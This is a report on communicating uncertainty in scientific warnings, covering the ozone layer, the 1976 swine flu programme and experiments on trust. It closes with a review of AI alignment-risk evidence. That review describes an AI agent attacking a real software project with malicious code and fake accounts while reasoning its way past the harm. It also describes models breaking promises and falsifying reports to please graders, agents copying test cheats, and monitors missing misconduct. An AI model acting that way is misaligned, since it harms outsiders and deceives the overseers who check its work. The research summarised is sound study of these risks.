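Joseph Califano, who became Health Secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard scholars, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they accepted that officials had reason to prepare a vaccine, but mainly criticized them for deciding too much too early. Making the vaccine was urgent in March, but giving it to everyone was a separate decision that could have waited until the summer.

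At a meeting in March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington and one of the CDC's outside advisers, asked at what point to stop and store the vaccine instead. Officials never named the evidence that would make them change course, so months without an outbreak did not force them to reconsider. They could have said in March, for example, that they would store the vaccine if no other outbreak had appeared by 1 September.

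In a 2006 article, Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme, argued that stockpiling the vaccine would not have been safe, because influenza could spread across the country faster than health workers could distribute the vaccine, and people need about two weeks to develop immunity. This is a strong objection to waiting for the first American outbreak, but a weaker one to reviewing the programme in September, when officials had six months of new evidence. After a review, they might still have decided to go ahead, but they would have had to explain why.

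The cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome do not by themselves show that the programme was a bad bet. The 1918 pandemic killed about 650 of every 100,000 Americans. If a new pandemic would have been as deadly and the vaccine would have prevented every death, then even a 1 in 650 chance of a pandemic would have justified accepting one extra case of the syndrome, usually not fatal, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Both assumptions favour the programme, since doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many patients in 1918, and no influenza vaccine works perfectly. But in March the potential benefit was large enough to take seriously. By December there was much less reason to expect a pandemic, and the side effect had appeared.

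Sencer lost his job early in 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg also faulted officials for paying too little attention to their institutions' long-term credibility. However, the programme's failure is not good evidence of how much public trust they lost. Psychologists have since run experiments on the effect of false alarms.

### Comparing the two warnings

| | Ozone | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 to 20 per cent in 1976, for the eventual average loss | No official probability |
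| Who issued the estimate | University chemists, then Academy and international panels | The CDC, which also proposed and ran the programme |
| Room to adjust the policy | Regular reviews and a procedure for tightening limits | Officials could stop, but had not planned when to do so |
| What would change their minds | Dates for review, but no specific findings | One adviser asked, and nobody set a test |

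The range was useful in the ozone case mainly because it prepared policymakers for revisions. For swine flu, Neustadt and Fineberg found that the experts had quite different odds in mind, and officials could have learned this by asking. A low probability might not have changed Ford's decision to order the vaccine, but it would have made a million deaths harder to treat as the forecast.

The CDC was also in a harder position than the Academy. Once Ford had announced the programme, any doubt the CDC expressed about the size of the threat would also have cast doubt on its own plan. The Academy's panels could halve their estimate without having to cancel anything. Outside advisers did not fully solve this problem, because Salk and Sabin supported the programme at the start, though Sabin later argued for storing the vaccine.

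Neither group said clearly what would change its mind. The ozone treaty specified when its members would reconsider its limits, but not which findings would lead them to tighten those limits. Du Pont, the largest producer of CFCs, came closer. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but it did not say what would count as reputable. Early in March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and Du Pont announced that it would phase CFCs out. Forecasters who name in advance what would change an estimate need to be more specific than Du Pont was in its promise.

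We cannot conclude that these four features explain the different endings. CFCs build up over decades, so governments had time to start with modest limits and tighten them, while Sencer had only months to act. Substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be affordable. And if the virus had spread that winter, people might now credit the same hasty programme with saving hundreds of thousands of lives, despite the missing range and the unanswered question.

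### Why chosen cases cannot give a failure rate

This comparison includes the ozone layer and swine flu because their outcomes were so different, and most collections of past warnings have a similar bias. People remember warnings that came true dramatically or failed embarrassingly. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings and 100 prove right. If historians remember half of the correct warnings but only 5 per cent of the others, they will have 50 successes and 45 failures, and warnings will seem to be right about half the time instead of one time in ten. If historians remembered failures more readily than successes, warnings would seem less reliable than they are.

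A warning that leads people to remove a danger can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Dangers that nobody warned about may not get on to the list at all, because there is no announcement to record.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) made one of the more systematic attempts to count false alarms, in a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary environmental or health regulation and judged only four to be false alarms, including the swine flu programme. This is good evidence that critics use the label too freely, but it does not show how often warnings fail, because the study started from a list of accusations. Measuring that would require recording warnings as people issue them, before anyone knows which will come true.

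## What experiments show about trust after a warning is revised

Nobody can say how much trust the CDC lost over swine flu in 1976, because nobody can observe what would have happened if its officials had given a range and set a date to review the programme. Psychologists and political scientists can make this kind of comparison in small experiments. They randomly assign people to read either a confident statement or a more careful one, tell them that the estimate has changed, and ask how much they trust the speaker.

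In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans about the models used to project the course of COVID-19. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection increased support for science-based policy at first. But news that a projection had reversed could reduce that increase, or even lower trust in science.

Lab News' *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* reports that messages that focused on the most alarming projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21 per cent, mainly among people who knew less about science. The 21 per cent could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

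Exaggeration can therefore work for a while. Suppose a confident warning gains 10 points of support now and loses 20 if the estimate is later reversed. With these invented figures, the warning gains support on average whenever the chance of a reversal is below one half, which is enough reason to give it for a speaker who cares only about support. A campaigner who needs to win a single vote next month may ignore the later loss.

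### Giving a range before the bad news

Kreps and Kriner found that people react badly when an outcome is worse than an earlier estimate. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns note in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* that this finding does not show whether giving a range around the estimate would have softened the reaction.

Stedtnitz's team tested this on 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants read a manufacturer's figures for an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw only a point estimate, and others also saw a range, with or without an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, they learned that the vaccine had done worse than the point estimate, at the pessimistic end of the range.

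Seeing a range did not initially make people less willing to have the vaccine. After bad news about its effectiveness, those who had seen a range were more willing to have it than those who had seen only the point estimate. After bad news about safety, they were also more willing, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The benefit was modest because the update lowered willingness by an average of only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, which left little loss to prevent.

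In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) measured trust in the speaker, which Stedtnitz and her colleagues did not, among 328 British adults. In one version of an announcement, a government representative confirmed that a vaccine was 60 per cent effective. In the other, the representative said it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure. All participants then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was nearer 40 per cent effective.

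The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, but the group that had heard the confident version lost more trust afterwards. The difference between the groups was 0.34 standard deviations (d = 0.34), which falls between what researchers conventionally call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). If the answers followed a bell curve, about 63 per cent of the people who heard the careful version would end up more trusting than the average person who heard the confident one.

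Being open about uncertainty seems to have helped even though the careful representative's range did not include the true figure of 40 per cent. But the two announcements also differed in other ways. The confident representative promised that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate", while the careful one only hoped it would. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of giving a range from the effect of promising less.

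In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues also found that a health authority lost less trust after new evidence contradicted it if it had stated its uncertainty at the start. In their experiment, a fictitious authority announced that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle, which later evidence contradicted. The announcement had four versions, described in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). One expressed no doubt, one expressed doubt without explaining it, and two gave a reason for the doubt, either that few people had received the vaccine so far or that tracking patients was difficult. Explaining the uncertainty did no apparent harm. The 800 participants were a convenience sample, so they may not represent the public.

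All three experiments tested a reassurance that proved too optimistic, which is closer to a missed warning than to a false alarm. They therefore can't show whether people would be more or less forgiving of an official who alarmed them unnecessarily than of one who told them a vaccine was safer than it was.

Studies of forecasters, which Batteux's team also reviewed, are mostly consistent with the vaccine results. People who learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the earlier forecasts put less blame on forecasters who had expressed uncertainty. Investors lost more trust in financial forecasters who had been wrong without admitting any doubt, but they did not withdraw their money. However, a study of geological forecasts found no evidence that certain and uncertain forecasters lost different amounts of credibility after an unlikely event.

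Officials can also prepare people for revisions without giving a number. According to Lab Manager's *Reminders of Ongoing Advances in Science Instill Trust in Changing Guidance*, researchers found that people judged experts more harshly after being reminded how often COVID-19 guidance had changed. Telling people that recommendations were expected to change as the science developed increased their trust.

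### Scientists who criticise their own work

Scientists who have already made a confident claim can still admit their doubts, though it is too late to add a range to the claim. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested how the public reacts to such admissions in two German-language experiments with 702 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist about one of his old studies. Depending on the version, he volunteered that he now doubted the findings because the study had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts because it had none. Participants rated the self-critical version as more honest and well-meaning, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale. His admission did not significantly change how expert they thought he was or how credible they expected his future research to be.

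The second experiment added a version in which he neither admitted nor denied doubt, to test whether admitting it had raised trust or denying it had lowered it. The average ratings for honesty and good intentions were 5.00 when he expressed doubt, 4.79 when he said nothing about it and 4.23 when he called his findings definite. Only the last differed significantly from the others. Denying doubt therefore made him less trusted. Admitting it did no harm, but there is no good evidence that it made him more trusted than saying nothing.

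The experiments have some weaknesses. The researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who completed the first one, 105 of them for misunderstanding what the psychologist had said, but people who misunderstand a real interview still form an opinion of the scientist. The second sample was young, highly educated and about four-fifths women. The invented study was about the best size for a group, and nobody had spent money or changed a law because of it.

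Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to the warnings in this report, because the mistake was an overstatement. A science blogger admitted overgeneralising from some results. Readers thought this blogger less expert than one who admitted nothing, but more honest and better-intentioned. Admitting to a careless claim may therefore make a speaker seem less expert, while saying that one's methods have since improved does not.

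Other researchers have studied how people judge scientists whose results failed to replicate, meaning that another team repeated the work and did not get the same result. In 2016, Charles Ebersole and colleagues surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers. People's opinions of a scientist depended more on how the scientist pursued the truth and responded to the failure than on whether the original result was correct. In 2015, Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg gave similar scenarios to 281 published scientists. Admitting the error harmed a researcher's reputation less than refusing to admit it. The scientists also overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a reputation.

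The research on published scientists is especially useful because Sagan and his co-authors cared about their colleagues' opinion as well as the public's. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and it is easier to be generous to an imaginary colleague than to a real rival.

Admitting a problem across a whole field has had less encouraging results. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* (Methner, Dahme and Menzel, 2023) summarises experiments in which people read that only 39 of 100 psychology studies had replicated. They trusted psychologists much less than people who read that 83 per cent had. Adding a short text about reforms, such as sharing data openly, did not restore trust.

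Methner's team suspected that the texts were too short. They showed 390 people a video about the failed replications. For half of them, the video also explained the reforms and ran about eleven minutes in total. The group that heard about the reforms trusted researchers slightly more, at 5.2 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.26), and also trusted current findings more. But they trusted findings from before the reforms less, at 3.7 against 4.4. Learning how researchers had fixed the problem apparently made people, reasonably, think less of the old results.

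### Trusting the scientist and believing the finding

Trusting a scientist is different from believing a particular finding, and this difference explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, which reports five studies with 2,034 participants. Intellectual humility means being aware that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong.

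In the first study, 298 people rated scientists in general. Those who thought scientists were humble also tended to trust them (correlation 0.62), but this does not show that humility causes trust. The next three studies were experiments with invented scientists. In one, 317 people read an article about a researcher working on treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague described her as unafraid "to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague described her as unafraid to assert what she knew, and the neutral version included neither description. Her average trust rating out of seven was 6.43 in the humble version, 5.62 in the arrogant version and 6.17 in the neutral version. As in the German experiments, only the arrogant version differed significantly from the neutral one.

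The next experiment, which had 369 participants and featured a psychologist, did find a gain over the neutral version, 6.46 against 5.98. Another, with 371 participants and a climate scientist, also measured whether people asked for information about the plant-rich diet she recommended. When she seemed humble, 36 per cent asked for it, compared with 21 per cent when she did not.

In these experiments, someone else described the scientist as humble. In the fifth study, 679 Americans read an interview with a scientist about the benefits of a break from social media. In three of the four versions, the scientist's own words showed some humility.

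| What the scientist emphasised | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral interview | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Willingness to change their mind and share credit | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust in the scientist were not statistically significant, perhaps because trust was already near the top of the scale. But describing the limits of the results lowered belief in the research by about half a standard deviation.

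Koetke and colleagues call this effect a backfire, and for someone trying to persuade, it is. But if the finding's limits are real, a careful reader should believe it less after hearing about them. The effect is a problem only if people become more doubtful than the limits justify, and the experiment did not test that.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports a similar result from trials in Norway and the United States. Participants were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves against COVID-19 when they learned how uncertain the benefit was. The researchers considered this logical. Norwegians also found the information less trustworthy in one version, but there was no significant drop in trust in the American trial.

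Trust also depends on how a speaker expresses uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. As Stedtnitz's team summarise the results, describing uncertainty in words lowered trust in both the figures and their source, while a numerical range did not. In later experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people also found information less trustworthy when they were told only that uncertainty existed than when they were given a range, which shows how wrong the estimate might be. In one of the two studies, they found the source less trustworthy too.

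The broadest evidence on trust in the speaker is a meta-analysis by Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, which combined the results of 28 studies. It found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies showed no significant effect in either direction. An average can hide differences between audiences, however. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that people lose more trust when a speaker expresses doubt about evidence that fits what they already believe. If so, a careful warning may disappoint an official who already fears the danger but seem more trustworthy to a sceptical one.

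Together, these studies suggest that giving an honest range reduces trust in the speaker only a little, though it sometimes weakens support for the claim. If the estimate later changes, having given a range limits the loss of trust. A speaker who gave no range can still regain some trust by admitting doubt, and will probably do worse by insisting that nothing was wrong.

### Repeated false alarms

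Researchers can study false alarms outside surveys by looking at tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and roughly three-quarters are not followed by a tornado in the warned area. Forecasters worry that repeated false alarms will make people stop taking shelter.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher share of false alarms, after controlling for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. The study's strength is that it measures deaths rather than what people say they would do. But it was not a randomized experiment, so places with many false alarms may have differed in ways the economists could not measure.

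A decade later, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and came to a different conclusion. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's actual record. A high false alarm rate is unlikely to make people complacent if they don't keep track of it. But residents may not have remembered or reported accurately what they did during a warning.

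Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, controlled the rate of false alarms in a laboratory experiment published in 2015. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. They made better decisions and followed the advice more often when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

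Stating the chance of ice probably helped because it let people see that a warning could be reasonable even when the roads did not freeze. A 30 per cent chance of ice implies no ice on seven nights out of ten, but if the forecaster only says "salt the roads", those seven nights seem like mistakes.

These findings apply only loosely to warnings about risks such as nuclear winter. A family can shelter from a tornado for half an hour without giving up much, and will hear another warning soon enough to learn from the last. A government that changes its weapons or bans a chemical gives up much more, and may never find out whether the danger was real.

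*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* (Wingen, Posten and Dohle, 2025) tested in Germany whether lower trust leads people to take fewer precautions. Some participants read ten real statements by scientists about COVID-19, eight of which had proved correct, while others read ten by the same scientists, only two of which had. In a preliminary test, this produced a large difference in trust (d = 0.74).

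Yet experiments covering 3,761 people found no evidence that the loss of trust changed their plans to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. In one experiment, the people who had read the mostly wrong statements were slightly keener on masks and vaccination. The researchers suspected that the errors had frightened people by making the pandemic seem beyond scientific understanding.

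A failed forecast may therefore damage scientists' reputations without making people reject what they recommend. But none of the statements were about the precautions themselves, and people might react differently if they learned that scientists had been wrong about whether masks worked. After more than a year of the pandemic, the participants also had many other reasons for their plans, while a lawmaker may have little to rely on besides the experts' word.

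### Scientists who argue for a policy

Sagan's critics objected to his campaign for arms cuts as well as to his estimates. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether such advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility, using a national sample of 1,235 Americans. Each person read one of six statements attributed to an invented climate scientist, ranging from a report of evidence to support for a particular policy. His credibility was about equally high after five of the statements, including one calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

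People seem to have objected to that policy, or been surprised to hear it from him, more than they objected to a scientist having a view. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

Less favourable evidence comes from a 2020 study by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland, cited in *Preregistration (2026)*, a research plan for a large American trial. People trusted climate scientists less if they had read that, to deal with climate change, they should change their behaviour or the government should change its policies. This result may differ from Kotcher's partly because Palm's participants judged the profession behind the message rather than a named individual. People may also resist requests to change how they live more than calls for limits on power plants.

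In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, majorities in most countries agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. But someone can approve of this in general and still distrust a scientist who argues for a policy they dislike. None of this work tested trust in an advocate whose estimate later changed. An audience might then suspect that the scientist had chosen the policy before making the estimate, which would be harder to forgive than an ordinary mistake.

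### How a lawmaker's position differs

Nearly all the participants were members of the public, apart from the researchers whom Ebersole's and Fetterman's teams questioned. Most read a short text about a stranger and answered questions within minutes. No experiment included lawmakers, who may hear from the same scientist at several hearings over a decade and whose staff can look up the scientist's earlier statements.

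A long relationship between a scientist and a lawmaker could make honest ranges more valuable, because the lawmaker is more likely to see the estimate change. It could also make a single error matter less, because the lawmaker has other evidence of the scientist's judgement. These are plausible guesses based on experiments on other people.

Long-term evidence is lacking, and a 2025 review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, calls for studies of lasting as well as immediate reactions to uncertainty. The large American trial, registered in April 2026, is designed to compare 20 messages meant to increase trust in climate scientists. The plan is to question people who saw one of the five most effective messages again about a week later. A week is better than a few minutes, but much shorter than the two years between the *Parade* article and the first milder estimates. No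 scientist admits a mistake in any of the 20 messages. The closest are an interview about how climate science corrects itself and an article on how well old climate models predicted warming despite some flaws.

The experiments also largely leave out opponents. In the three vaccine studies, participants learned of the revision from a brief, neutral update, and nobody told them that it discredited everything the speaker had said. A lawmaker will often hear about a revision from someone who wants to use it against the speaker. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which experts were seen as less credible when half of them asserted a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when they all agreed that the link was uncertain. An opponent who can present a revision as a quarrel between experts may therefore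 damage trust more than the revision itself does.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of COVID-19 science reduced trust more when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans. Democrats were generally more supportive of the scientists at the time, so their criticism may have seemed less predictable. By the same reasoning, a revision might hurt trust in a warning most when a former ally cites it against the warning. Schneider's public revision of nuclear winter gave critics a revision to cite.

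## What the evidence for AI alignment risk supports

A lawmaker who hears that AI could end human life usually hears only the conclusion of a four-step argument. First, AI models already sometimes act against their developers' intent. Second, more capable models may develop lasting aims that conflict with ours. Third, people may be unable to notice or correct this. Fourth, the result could be a disaster, and at worst extinction.

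The evidence for these steps is very uneven. Some claims are measurements, or direct observations, some are inferences that someone argues must follow from the observations, and some are judgements, which people believe without a model that yields the answer. In nuclear winter research, the height of wildfire smoke is a measurement, the height of smoke from a burning city is mostly an inference, and the probability of a nuclear war is a judgement.

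| Step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models sometimes act against their developers' intent | Measurement | Researchers have recorded it in tests and in a few real incidents |
| More capable models may hold lasting aims that conflict with ours | Inference | Experiments show related tendencies, mostly in particular settings |
| People may be unable to detect or correct this | Inference | Tests and monitors have missed things, but people could still study and retrain the models |
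| The result could be disaster or extinction | Judgement | No observation or agreed model gives a probability |

### The attack on a real software project

The best-documented AI misconduct comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, it asked AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and ran without some safety filters because the institute wanted to find out what they were capable of. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations.

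eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that these actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19, and a model from its rival OpenAI took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

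Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if he or she were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, we would learn more from the incident about a confusing test than about the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the institute's inquiry. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, 25 times for each number of additions. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

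With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from the two companies also frequently continued after additions that led them to say, when asked, that an attack would do harm. For three of the five, however, the gap between their answers and their actions almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

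The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In about 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although the date was correct. The researchers identified 15 invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they did not have the information about the model's training that could confirm this.

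Eight models were then tested in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or less, and two of them never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or this suspicion explains the improvement. The institute's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

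### How often does this happen?

The incident shows that a model can behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often models do so in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) in an exercise about breaking into computers with the safeguards off.

A second source, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four other cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Someone had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had then connected the test to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious. That is only about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but most of those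 transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misconduct.

Other tests have found nothing alarming. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four leading models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage. The two results do not conflict, because these models were earlier than Mythos 5 and had a different task.

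The inquiry covers only cybersecurity exercises. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond finishing its immediate task, or that a later model would. But a model can do serious damage without lasting goals. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the attack would have caused real harm, whatever the reason for it.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Whether future models may hold conflicting aims depends on what training teaches them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may learn to do whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

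Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

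Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, in a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. Each figure is based on roughly 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

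The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had already broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more obedient. But the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main tests.

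This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that training can strengthen a tendency its developers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues expect more training of this kind to strengthen it further. However, the versions they tested had received no safety training and all came from a single training run, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The second kind would be more worrying because it would have no reason to behave well once nobody could change it.

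The theoretical case goes further than these results. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. It argues that a system able to solve long, hard problems must keep working towards a result despite obstacles, that this is much the same as having a goal, and that current methods cannot ensure the goal is the right one. Mythos 5 did keep going despite obstacles, but persisting with an assigned task is different from keeping an aim of one's own from one task to the next, and neither study showed a model doing that.

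### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one AI agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

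Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" in that record, 94 per cent then cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, especially if they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

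Much of this has a fairly ordinary explanation. The record showed the agents code that worked when every honest solution had failed, and "accepted" looks like permission. Even among agents working alone, with no teammate to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

The tendency to cheat also faded. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. These results are weak evidence that these models have lasting aims, and if anything suggest that they don't.

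Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. He cites a study in which an earlier Anthropic model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in a real company. They also do not show that more capable agents would copy more serious misconduct. They do show that a developer who tests agents individually could measure a cheating rate of 7 per cent and later find a much higher rate when the same agents work together.

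### Can people notice and correct it?

People have already missed some misconduct by AI models. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed an attack from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Järviniemi and colleagues write that in one of Anthropic's cases, the company's transcript monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

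A good test score is also weak evidence of how a model will behave at other times if the model behaved well because it detected signs of a test. UK AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent" and considers them much harder than tests of capability, because the tester has to find out what a model will do, not only what it can do.

But the institute's security team caught the July incident from its data traffic, and researchers could reconstruct it because the model had written out its reasoning. Retraining may also work. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of the invented scenarios, compared with 60 per cent for Mythos 5, although this is one of the improvements that might have occurred because the model knew it was being tested.

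In all three studies, the researchers could rerun the models, change their instructions and compare the results. The claim that nobody will be able to correct some future system is therefore still an inference. It becomes more plausible if models improve at recognising tests faster than people improve at designing them, and the inquiry found signs that several recent models can recognise tests.

### From conflicting aims to extinction

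No experiment can measure the last step in the argument, from today's AI to human extinction. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI would not stop improving at the human level. They point to the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never having beaten a professional to beating the best ones. They also argue that a system much more capable than humans would be lethally dangerous if it had the wrong goals. If researchers build such a capable system with anything like today's methods, they say, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

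Success at Go is poor evidence that an AI system could gain power over people, though such an attempt might still work. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times. An AI system trying to gain power would have to deal with opponents, factories and supplies that it could not simulate as well.

The claim that AI could cause human extinction is also much stronger than the claim that it could cause a disaster. Brian Martin objected that people in Tasmania could survive a nuclear winter. His objection is weaker when applied to AI, because a hostile AI system might hunt for survivors, but an account of how an AI system could kill everyone is still only a scenario.

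### Where the extinction probabilities come from

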